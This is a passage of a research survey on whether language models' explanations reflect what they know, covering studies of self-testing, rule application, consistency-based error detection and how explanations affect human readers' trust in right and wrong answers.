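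In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari and Monteiro also had models test themselves. A model writes a passage about a topic, writes questions and answers based on the passage, and then answers the questions without seeing the passage or the earlier answers. The models wrote detailed explanations but did less well on questions about them. Asgari and Monteiro attribute this to limits in how models represent knowledge and reason with it.

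Part of this gap may arise because some of the answers that the model wrote for its own questions are wrong. When a model writes a passage, the preceding sentences can also lead it to a fact, and Calderon and colleagues found that models can often complete a fact in context that they cannot recall when asked directly. Scores on the self-made questions correlate moderately with scores on ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so the test seems to measure general competence at least as much as a specific fault in explaining.

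### When the prompt supplies the rule

Models can also fail to apply a rule that is stated in the prompt, so memorised definitions are not the only source of the gap. In an experiment from *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B had to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. In one version of the prompt, the model was instructed to assume that the statement was true, read from left to right, and switch to false at the first counterexample. This method helped on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer.

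The model could therefore describe the rule but not apply it reliably. A person checking a very long column by eye will also make mistakes, but those mistakes don't mean she doesn't know what "positive" means. The experiment shows how far this 2024 model can apply a rule before it starts making errors. That limits what users can rely on it to do, but it is different from not knowing the rule.

*MalruleLib* (2026) tests whether models can follow wrong rules, such as a pupil's faulty method in mathematics. Models solved 65.7% of the problems correctly. When the form of the problem changed, their accuracy in predicting the answer a given misconception would produce was only 40.5%, or 46.5% with worked steps. They still had trouble when the prompt stated the misconception.

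Training may explain why a model drifts back to the correct method when it is applying a faulty one. Training data contains a great deal of correct mathematics and very little text that follows a wrong procedure consistently, and developers train models to correct mistakes. A model that drifts back may still understand the faulty method.

### Medal-level answers with patchy rules

Good answers with poor explanations are easiest to spot when graders mark both. At the International Linguistics Olympiad, secondary school students receive a small sample of an unfamiliar language, such as sentences with translations. They work out its grammar and translate new material. They must also state the rules they found, and the jury scores the rules and answers separately.

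Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, gave AI systems the five individual problems from the 2026 contest, which no model could have seen in training. Members of the official jury marked the work of five systems with the rubrics they use for contestants. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the gold medal cutoff of 70.0 and enough for fourth place among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, a silver medal score.

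The jury nevertheless found faults in how the models explained their work. Human contestants tend to build one compact analysis that covers all the data, but the models reasoned from one task to the next and sometimes gave contradictory accounts of the same feature of a language. The prompts encouraged this by asking for a separate explanation with every task.

In early tasks on Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini wrongly proposed that the language forms words for objects by doubling colour words. When a later task asked explicitly how the colour words are formed, Gemini dropped this theory and gave the correct one, that some colour words come from doubling and others from comparison.

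Anyone who saw only the early tasks would have concluded that the model couldn't work out the rule. Sánchez and colleagues take the switch to mean that Gemini could in principle recover the right rules, but it doesn't show that Gemini was using them all along. Gemini may have worked them out only when a question required them, and its earlier answers may have rested on the wrong theory or on no theory. Either way, the model could do more than its early explanations suggested, and asking directly was enough to reveal this.

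Other faults were matters of convention. The models often explained a tense by giving one example verb in the past and another in the future, without naming the suffixes. The jury gives no marks for this, although a reader could work out the rule from the examples. Contestants learn what the jury wants by studying published solutions. But some faults were gaps in the analysis itself. No model isolated the element "-a-" that appears in Komnzo sentences about the more distant past, and Gemini divided one Komnzo verb wrongly, then invented a sound change to justify the division.

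Sánchez and colleagues also scored the answers automatically, without looking at the explanations. The difference between the two scores may not measure the quality of the explanations.

| System | Jury score | Automatic score | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 | 45.0 |
| Best answers from four mid-size open models | 20.3 | 33.5 | 23.2 |
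| Top entry limited to a small computing budget | 5.9 | 19.8 | 12.4 |

The gap between the automatic score and the jury score has several causes. The automatic score combines exact matches with a measure of how many short runs of letters an answer shares with the correct one, and a weak model can earn credit on that measure by copying words from the question. Counting only exact matches shrinks the gap from 13.2 points to 2.9 for the four open models. The jury also gives harder problems more points, while the automatic score weights all problems equally. Missing explanations also account for some of the low jury scores. Many of the leading small-budget entries came with templated or meaningless explanations, in some cases copies of the same sentence.

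### Right choices without the supporting facts

A model can answer correctly while stating a rule that is wrong or vague. It can also lack the facts that would justify a correct answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for such cases with 2,925 questions about scientists. Each question describes a person in terms that broadly fit two similar scientists, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist and Foreign Member of the Royal Society who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and gives Edward Witten and Albert Einstein as the options. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did.

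A justification for choosing Witten would rest on those two facts. One true answer is yes and the other is no, so a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer about both men, and its answers about the prize give no basis for choosing between them. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each with two levels of reasoning. Models that knew only one of the two facts still chose the right scientist 59–81% of the time, depending on the model and setting, compared with 50% for guessing. In another 182 cases, a model got both facts backwards, so its answers pointed to the wrong person, but it still chose the right one in 106 of them.

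DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning got both facts right in only 62% of the cases where it chose correctly. Hu and colleagues suggest that some of its other correct choices may rely on shortcuts, which are associations that happen to point to the right answer without being a reason for it, such as a link between a name and a university.

Luck explains more of these answers than shortcuts do. In the 1,133 cases where DeepSeek knew exactly one fact, it chose correctly 665 times, and guessing would have produced about 567 correct choices. Chance therefore doesn't account for roughly 98 of the 1,836 correct choices in total. Fame doesn't explain them either, because models that knew only one fact chose the more famous scientist no more than half the time.

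The model may be relying on degrees of belief that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show, rather than on a shortcut. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to Witten having the prize and 95% to Einstein having it. It will answer yes for both and be wrong about Witten, but it can still tell that Witten is less likely to have the prize. It then has relevant knowledge that its answers about the individual facts don't express. The experiment cannot distinguish such knowledge from a lucky association.

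The opposite failure was also common. Models that answered both factual questions correctly still chose the wrong scientist in 2.0% to 34.5% of cases, depending on the model and setting. As with the definitions, they had the relevant knowledge but did not always use it. When the prompt included full profiles of both candidates, overall error rates fell to 3.4% or less, so the models could easily compare the two when given the facts.

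### Tacit knowledge and shortcuts

A chess grandmaster who can judge a position but can't explain her judgment has tacit knowledge. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". If language models have tacit knowledge, their failure to state a rule would be no stronger evidence of ignorance than the grandmaster's.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that language models must have abilities that human-readable rules can't capture. If a set of such rules could describe everything a language model does, it would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built from "if this, then that" rules gathered in interviews with specialists. But expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist,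 and that whatever makes language models better must lie in the part that rules leave out.

Cheng attributes this to the way the variables in skilled work depend on one another. Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*, finds the best cut from the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the force he applies and the wear on his blade. The best value of each depends on all the others. Cheng claims that such knowledge is impossible to write down even in principle, because the skill can't be split into the separate pieces that rules come in. Polanyi's readers have mostly assumed instead that it is tacit because there is too much of it to write down.

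The argument proves less than it is meant to. The expert systems people managed to write were weak, but better readable rules may still exist. Physicists often describe variables that depend on one another with short equations, so such variables do not rule out readable rules in principle. The conclusion also applies only to a complete description of a model's behaviour on every input. A single answer may still have a short and complete justification, as "91 is not prime" does, so the argument is not a good reason for a model to fail to give one.

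There is better evidence that some competence goes beyond the criteria people can write down. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 42 tasks of predicting human choices, such as which academic papers win prizes or which stories readers vote up. The researchers searched for measurable features and written criteria that predict these choices, then trained a language model directly on the texts and outcomes. The trained model predicted the choices better than the features and criteria did in every field. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in fields such as creative writing and peer review.

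The remainder could be taste that nobody can articulate, or a cue unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted a joke. Spangher and colleagues screened for such cues and estimated how much the criteria they had missed would add. They say that they have ruled out competing explanations but have not positively shown that the remainder is tacit knowledge. Their caution is reasonable, because a screen can only catch the kinds of cue that someone thought to look for.

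A model gives the same answers on familiar cases whether it follows a rule it cannot state or a shortcut that happens to work. In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. All of her past answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule that gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Only a new sum with a number that large, like 68 plus 57, can distinguish the two rules. If she could say which rule she was following, her explanation would be evidence of how she would answer sums she has not tried. A model that cannot explain its answers does not provide this evidence, so it has to be tested on new cases.

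Passing such a test is strong evidence that a model can apply a rule. The olympiad problems were new to every model, so Claude Opus 4.8 cannot have remembered the answers, however flawed its explanations were. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in which the habitual answer is wrong, inspired by one that asks whether a car's owner should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which is sensible for almost any trip of that length, but the car has to be at the car wash. On ordinary questions about short trips, a model that uses this shortcut would look just as competent as one that considers the purpose of the trip. On the 500 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong action in 3.6% of cases and DeepSeek V3.2 in 36.4%.

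## Using a model's justifications to estimate whether its answer is right

Testing a model on new cases works only if you can grade its answers. People who ask a question usually don't know the answer, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate whether a model is right without knowing the correct answer. They ask the model for more material about its answer, such as reasons or related facts, and check whether it is consistent. The best-known methods date from 2023 and 2024. Their reported figures are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested, but the results still show what this kind of check can and can't detect.

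### The assumption behind the methods

The idea comes from questioning witnesses. People who remember an event can describe it from several angles and mostly agree with themselves, which is harder for people who have to invent each new detail. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) formalises the equivalent assumption for language models, that correct outputs tend to resemble one another while wrong ones tend to differ. This is plausible because most questions have few right answers and many wrong ones, so independent guesses seldom match, though something such as a popular myth can still lead them to the same wrong answer.

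### Averaging over explanations

*Cycles of Thought* (Becker and Soatto, 2024) introduces stable explanations, a confidence score for multiple-choice questions that relies on this assumption. The model first writes several explanations for a question, five in the main tests, and rates how well each one follows logically from the question. The researchers scale these ratings to add up to 1 and use them as weights. The model then reads the question again with each explanation in turn, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the answer they are checking.

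confidence in the answer = sum of (weight of explanation × probability of the answer given that explanation)

Suppose three explanations have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the answer's probabilities after the model reads each one are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The confidence is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.71, compared with 0.60 for a plain average. The weighted figure is higher because the explanation that points to a different answer fits the question worst and so has the lowest weight. Weighting is meant to discount empty explanations such as "the answer is always (a)", which might make the model confident in an answer without giving any reason for it.

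Becker and Soatto tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on questions about everyday knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine, law and physics. The table gives the average AUROC over the five datasets.

| Source of the confidence score | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.610 | 0.671 |
| Confidence stated for each of several guesses | 0.619 | 0.731 |
| Probability of the answer without an explanation | 0.742 | 0.797 |
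| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| Stable explanations | 0.800 | 0.859 |

On GPT-4 Turbo, stable explanations clearly beat agreement among repeated answers, but only on some subjects. On common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.948 for stable explanations and 0.794 for agreement, and on everyday knowledge it was 0.875 and 0.734. Agreement was slightly better on medicine and physics. Stable explanations did not improve calibration. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, their calibration error was 0.189, compared with 0.150 for agreement.

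Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's explanations for the same question agree with each other. They used 100 questions from each of three sets of mathematical word problems and two sets of common-sense questions, with models from InstructGPT to GPT-4. They either paraphrased each question ten times or asked it five times with some randomness in the model's word choice. Another model then matched steps with the same meaning in the new explanation and the original. The score is the share of steps in both explanations that have a match. If a three-step and a five-step explanation have two matched steps each, the score is 4 out of 8, or 0.5.

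The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in their explanations. The ratings averaged 94.46%, and most were close to 100%, so they could hardly separate good explanations from bad ones. Consistency seemed more useful, as explanations of correct answers were more consistent on average than explanations of wrong ones.

That difference is weaker than it sounds. An appendix reports 20 tests of it, covering two models, five datasets and both ways of repeating the question. Only four differences were statistically significant, all for InstructGPT on word problems and none for the newer GPT-3.5. In six of the 20 tests, the wrong answers had the more consistent explanations. Tests on 100 questions can miss a small difference, but a difference that small would be little help in judging whether any single answer is right.

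### Questioning the model about its answer

A model that chooses what to put in an explanation may leave out the weak point of its answer, which cross-examination is meant to find. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had a second model, the examiner, question the first about a claim it had made. The examiner could ask follow-up questions before judging the claim correct or incorrect. One model can play both roles if given different instructions for each. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

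Cohen and colleagues tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT on 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. When they asked it whether it was sure, it said no for only 18–36% of its wrong claims, depending on the dataset. They also had one instance of ChatGPT cross-examine another about each claim three times, and took a majority vote on whether to reject the claim. This method rejected 76–84% of the wrong claims, and 82–87% of the claims it rejected were wrong.

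We can put these results into the odds formula if we ask whether a claim is right rather than whether the model knows it. On PopQA, a dataset of factual questions, 45.6% of ChatGPT's claims were right. The examiner rejected 84% of the wrong claims and, by implication, about 15% of the right ones. A rejection therefore lowered the chance that a claim was right from 46% to 13%, and an acceptance raised it to about 82%.

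Cohen and colleagues attribute much of their method's success to follow-up questions. With GPT-3 as both examiner and examinee, a score that penalizes missed errors and false alarms fell from 78.0 to 68.3 on questions from real web searches when the follow-ups were removed. But the 78.0 came from voting over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so the improvement on this dataset seems to come mainly from repetition.

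Other methods don't use explanations and instead look for support in related facts. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from an answer to the question. For example, a model lists the cast of the 1995 film *Jumanji*, then a model is given only that list and guesses the question five times. If the cast is invented, the guesses should be about other films. Another program turns the original question and the guesses into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the guesses are to the original. If the average similarity is below 0.91, the method flags the answer as a hallucination.

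The test covered 3,000 films, 3,000 books and the capitals of 181 countries. When three models guessed the questions, the AUROC for films was between 0.818 and 0.874, depending on which model had written the answers. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares an answer with other answers to the same question, scored between 0.782 and 0.820. GPT-3 did almost as well when it alone guessed the questions for its own answers. But when Meta's small Llama 2 7B worked alone, it lost nearly all of its advantage over SelfCheckGPT on films and fell behind on books, scoring 0.761 against 0.784. Part of the signal about whether Llama's answers were right had therefore come from what the other models knew.

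*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to invented books and papers. The researchers had each model list 1,000 titles on computer science topics and searched the web for the exact wording. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles and Llama 2 70B 66.2%. The researchers then asked the model an indirect question, who wrote a given title, rather than directly asking whether the title existed. They asked it in three separate conversations and had the same model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. Like the *PhantomBench* questions about what invented terms mean, the indirect question can lead a model to make up an answer, but lists that disagree suggest that the title is invented.

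Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. For GPT-4, the stronger model, the best direct question did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.887 compared with 0.878 for indirect questions. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model. The method also wrongly flagged real papers as fabricated when a model could recognise a title but couldn't name the authors. In those cases, the inconsistent answers reflected a gap in what the model could recall about the paper.

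Researchers are still developing such methods. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) picks out the key facts in an answer, asks the model about each one, and compares the replies with the original answer. It reports that this detects errors better than earlier self-checking methods and methods that use a model's internal states.

### When wrong answers have consistent support

These methods can fail because false statements can support one another. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Yehuda and colleagues found models that could reconstruct the original question from an answer they had hallucinated. A cast list with one invented actor also passed, because the rest of the list still identified the film.

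Cohen and colleagues sampled cases where an examiner accepted a false claim and found that in about 80% of them, the model that made the claim had also answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. They suspect that such models have stored sets of false facts that agree with one another. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners and, when questioned, added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each, but the two false statements are consistent because both are true of a cube.

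How common such errors are depends on the questions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 16 models, many of them small and old, and varied the form of the prompt, for instance by shuffling the options. They called a question consistent if two randomly chosen forms had at least an 80% chance of producing the same answer. A question just qualifies if nine forms out of ten produce one answer and the tenth produces another, since the chance is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

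The models were about 25–30% accurate on both a medical dataset and TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions that Becker and Soatto also used. More than half of their answers to the medical questions changed with the form of the prompt, whereas on TruthfulQA they tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing methods for detecting hallucinations detect consistency, not correctness, so they miss repeated misconceptions.

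This seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.948 that stable explanations reached on TruthfulQA, but the difference may be due to the models. GPT-4 Turbo answered 85% of its TruthfulQA questions correctly, so it had presumably learned that most of the myths were false, and it may have been uncertain about many of those it still got wrong. A weaker model that has absorbed a myth has no such uncertainty for the method to detect. The experiments also used different prompts and ways of scoring answers, so comparing them can't show whether the models explain the difference.

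Consistent errors may persist in better models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, inconsistent errors become much rarer, but errors that recur across repeated samples stay as frequent or become more so. Mancoridis and colleagues also found that reasoning models seldom contradicted themselves when judging their own examples, so a consistency check would detect little. The absence of contradictions is then weaker evidence that an answer is right.

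### Medical answers with plausible explanations

*Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined whether asking for an explanation makes medical answers more reliable. It used 4,989 multiple-choice exam questions written in Arabic, along with machine translations into English. Five models either chose an option directly or wrote an explanation first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last two models listed specialise in medicine.

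| Model | Arabic, answer only | Arabic, with explanation | English, answer only | English, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 62.9 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1 | 46.3 | 57.6 | 57.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| Meditron 3 70B | 51.1 | 28.7 | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Med42 70B | 33.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 33.4 |

The largest gain was about 4 points and the largest loss about 25. Each model had the same stored knowledge and faced the same questions in both conditions, so missing medical knowledge cannot account for the losses. The length limit for this task, 70 tokens (word-pieces) or about 45 English words, may explain some of them. A model that ran out of room before naming an option would have got the question wrong however much it knew.

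When the researchers read the output, they found many wrong answers with medically plausible or partly correct explanations. They concluded that free-form explanations alone are not a reliable sign of correctness. Stated confidence was also unreliable, since answers given with higher confidence were less accurate on average in both Arabic (a correlation of −0.56) and English (−0.50).

Abouzahir and colleagues didn't score the explanations, so they couldn't compare scores for right and wrong answers to measure how well explanations predict correctness. In some of their examples, the explanation supports the correct option but the model selects a different one. The explanation is then better evidence of what the model knows than the answer is. Comparing the explanation with the chosen option would reveal the conflict, even though the explanation looks fine when read alone.

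### What the content of an explanation adds

Most of this evidence concerns whether a model's statements agree with each other, rather than whether its reasons are good. Cross-examination is a partial exception, because the examiner can ask about things that must be true if the claim is true. The stable explanations method also checks content by weighting explanations for logical fit, but those weights contributed little. When Becker and Soatto weighted every explanation from GPT-3.5 Turbo equally, the AUROC fell by at most 0.02 on any dataset and rose slightly on two. Most of the benefit came from how strongly the explanations, taken together, led the model to one answer.

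The fluency of an explanation is even less helpful. Becker and Soatto had GPT-3.5 Turbo explain right and wrong answers to the TruthfulQA questions, then calculated how probable each explanation was according to the model's own word predictions. The probabilities for the two groups overlapped so much that fluency hardly distinguished them. Ratings of logical fit were more useful because some explanations for wrong answers scored distinctly low.

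Newer methods examine the reasons more closely. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) breaks an explanation into short statements and turns them into yes-or-no questions. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and a Sikh guest hands out flyers. Asked who was giving, a model wrote that the Jewish guest was giving items, but then chose the Sikh guest. For each question, such as whether donating items is giving, the method also generates the reply that would be consistent with the model's earlier response.

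Villa and colleagues tested the quality of these questions, not whether the replies predict errors. They used 20 responses by an older model. At least two of three human raters gave full marks to 45% of the questions from the best version, compared with 38.3% for the best language model working without the step that extracts statements. Villa and colleagues also caution that consistency cannot replace faithfulness.

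*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) scores each step of an argument by whether it follows from earlier steps that are themselves likely to be sound. Suppose the first step has a 90% chance of being sound, and the second is certain to follow if the first is sound but has only a 20% chance of following otherwise. The second step then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. This way, a step doesn't score highly just because it follows from an earlier mistake. *VecCISC* (2026) more simply has a critic model read an answer with its reasoning and give a confidence from 0 to 1 that the answer is correct. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) counts a justification as good if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

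Checking the logic of a model's justification can show whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the premises are true. One model in the study by Ganesh and colleagues kept choosing the antibiotic tetracycline for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. The argument that she should take a tetracycline because tetracyclines treat Lyme disease would look sound to any checker that overlooked the same risk.

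## What readers can tell from an explanation

An automatic check can test the logic of a justification, but in most conversations only the reader can check it. An explanation might help readers tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, or it might just make them more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. To distinguish these effects, an experiment has to measure how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

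### A score for justifications that expose errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes such a measure and calls the property error verifiability. Raters judge whether an answer is correct, once from the answer alone and once with its justification. The verdict without the justification sorts the answers into four groups:

- wrong answers that raters accepted (false positives, FP)
- wrong answers that they rejected (true negatives, TN)
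- right answers that they rejected (false negatives, FN)
- right answers that they accepted (true positives, TP)

For each group, the researchers find the share of verdicts that are correct when the justification is visible. The score is the average of the four shares:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

A rater who believes every justification gets shares of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and one who ignores the justifications and repeats the earlier verdicts gets 0, 1, 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so a score above 0.5 means that justifications correct mistaken verdicts at a higher rate than they overturn correct ones. The equal weights matter because a reader who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time has 90% accuracy without detecting any errors.

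The researchers asked 19 university students to judge 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. That is a difference of about four judgments in roughly 150, so the justifications probably didn't affect their accuracy. These students had passed a screening test and could often work out for themselves whether an answer was right.

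Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged the same answers. When they had to reply immediately, seeing justifications raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. Writing a short piece of reasoning first helped them about as much, raising their accuracy to 85.0% without any justification.

### Errors that raters miss

The main tests used the same three models in place of human readers, with whom they had agreed moderately well. These three raters judged seven other models' answers to questions from five benchmarks, two in mathematics and three in factual knowledge. The table shows results for four of the seven on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The middle columns give the share of verdicts that were correct when the raters could see the justification.

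| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, accepted before | Wrong, rejected before | Right, rejected before | Right, accepted before | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.3% | 0.479 | 0.844 | 0.405 | 0.890 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2% | 0.426 | 0.568 | 0.635 | 0.925 | 0.639 |
| Grok 4 | 71.6% | 0.073 | 0.198 | 0.899 | 0.988 | 0.539 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.052 | 0.275 | 0.932 | 0.995 | 0.563 |

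Raters who had rejected a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3 still rejected it only 27.5% of the time after reading the model's justification. With justifications, they accepted nearly all of its answers, right or wrong. When they read justifications from OLMo 2, a much weaker model, they still rejected most of the wrong answers they had rejected before.

The researchers conclude that models grow more persuasive as they improve, without their errors becoming easier to detect. The pattern appears in these data but has several possible causes. A stronger model's remaining mistakes tend to be on harder questions, where a small rater is also likely to go wrong. The raters could reason before judging the bare answer but not before judging the justified one, so they may have rejected fewer justified answers partly because they reasoned less. The grading program also marked a multiple-choice response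 wrong if it couldn't find an answer letter, so some of the "errors" that raters missed may have been right answers in an unexpected format. The pattern also has exceptions. On the competition problems, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest score of all seven models, 0.833.

Training on preferences between answers raised the small model Tulu 3.1's accuracy on school arithmetic from 65.9% to 82.2%. But raters then caught a smaller share of the wrong answers they had first accepted, 60.2% instead of 71.7%. Preference training may have made the wrong justifications more convincing, as the researchers suggest, or it may have removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones.

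Changing the style of a justification helped little. Rewriting it in numbered steps, in formal prose or in fewer words lowered the score on school arithmetic for all three models tested. Hedging only the answers a model was least sure of worked no better than hedging all of them.

Two methods did raise the score, both by adding information. In the first, a model compares the justification with other attempts at the same problem and rewrites it to show where they disagree. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083 on mathematics but lowered it for two of three models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, perhaps because the other attempts repeated the same misconception. The second method splits a justification into separate claims, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each one, and inserts a note beside any that it finds false or cannot verify. This raised the score by 0.026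 to 0.086 on factual questions. That gain comes from a second, stronger model's checks, so it doesn't show that the first model's explanations have become more revealing.

### What people think a model knows

A reader may miss an error because nothing in the model indicated it, or because the explanation left out the model's uncertainty. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence with a model's internal probabilities. They showed people a question with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Participants knew little about the subjects, so they had to rely mainly on the explanation.

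| Source of the answers | AUROC, model's internal confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| A small version of GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the explanations did not convey this information, and readers did little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also considerably overestimated the models' accuracy. The exact figures would differ with other models and questions, because these models are old and the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence.

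In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Readers were more confident after short explanations than after none, and more confident still after long ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence, so the longer explanations increased readers' trust without improving their judgment.

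Both gaps narrowed when the researchers looked only at cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Someone who knows that a model is probably wrong may still not know the right answer. When people overruled the model in these experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

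### Persuasive explanations

If length alone can raise confidence, deliberate persuasion might do more damage. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of the prediction. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

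The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. But people followed the model more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had the prediction alone. The increase was smaller and only marginally significant for persuasive explanations, and it tapered off for extreme ones, which also slowed people down. In an exploratory analysis, much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions.

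These explanations had little chance of helping, however well GPT-4o wrote them. Study hours and parents' education make a pass more or less likely, but no one can tell from them whether a particular student passed. A reader could judge whether the reasoning sounded sensible, but it would also sound sensible for many of the wrong predictions.

### Readers who can check

Explanations help more when readers can follow the reasoning to the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used logic questions from the American law school admission test, which contain everything needed to answer them. ChatGPT-5 answered 60% of the selected questions correctly. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also read its explanations got 72.5%. Those who read the explanations followed more of its correct answers (89.2%,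 compared with 62.5%) and replaced more of its wrong answers with the right one (47.5%, compared with 27.5%), so they showed better judgment as well as more trust. They still answered incorrectly on more than half of the questions the model got wrong.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. Seeing a model's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation, in words or as a heatmap, did not raise accuracy further (48.8%) but made people more confident. People could in principle have checked these explanations too, since the whole puzzle was visible. Matching a verbal description to shapes may be harder than following an argument, or the explanations may have been worse, since they came from other, older models.

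Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to find readers who could understand an explanation but not solve the problem. They gave groups of 25 school leavers hard entrance exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
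|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In their figures, however, the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones widened with every kind of explanation. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers without raising acceptance of wrong ones. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, which matters most where a mistake would have serious consequences. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the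 ranking of the explanations is uncertain.

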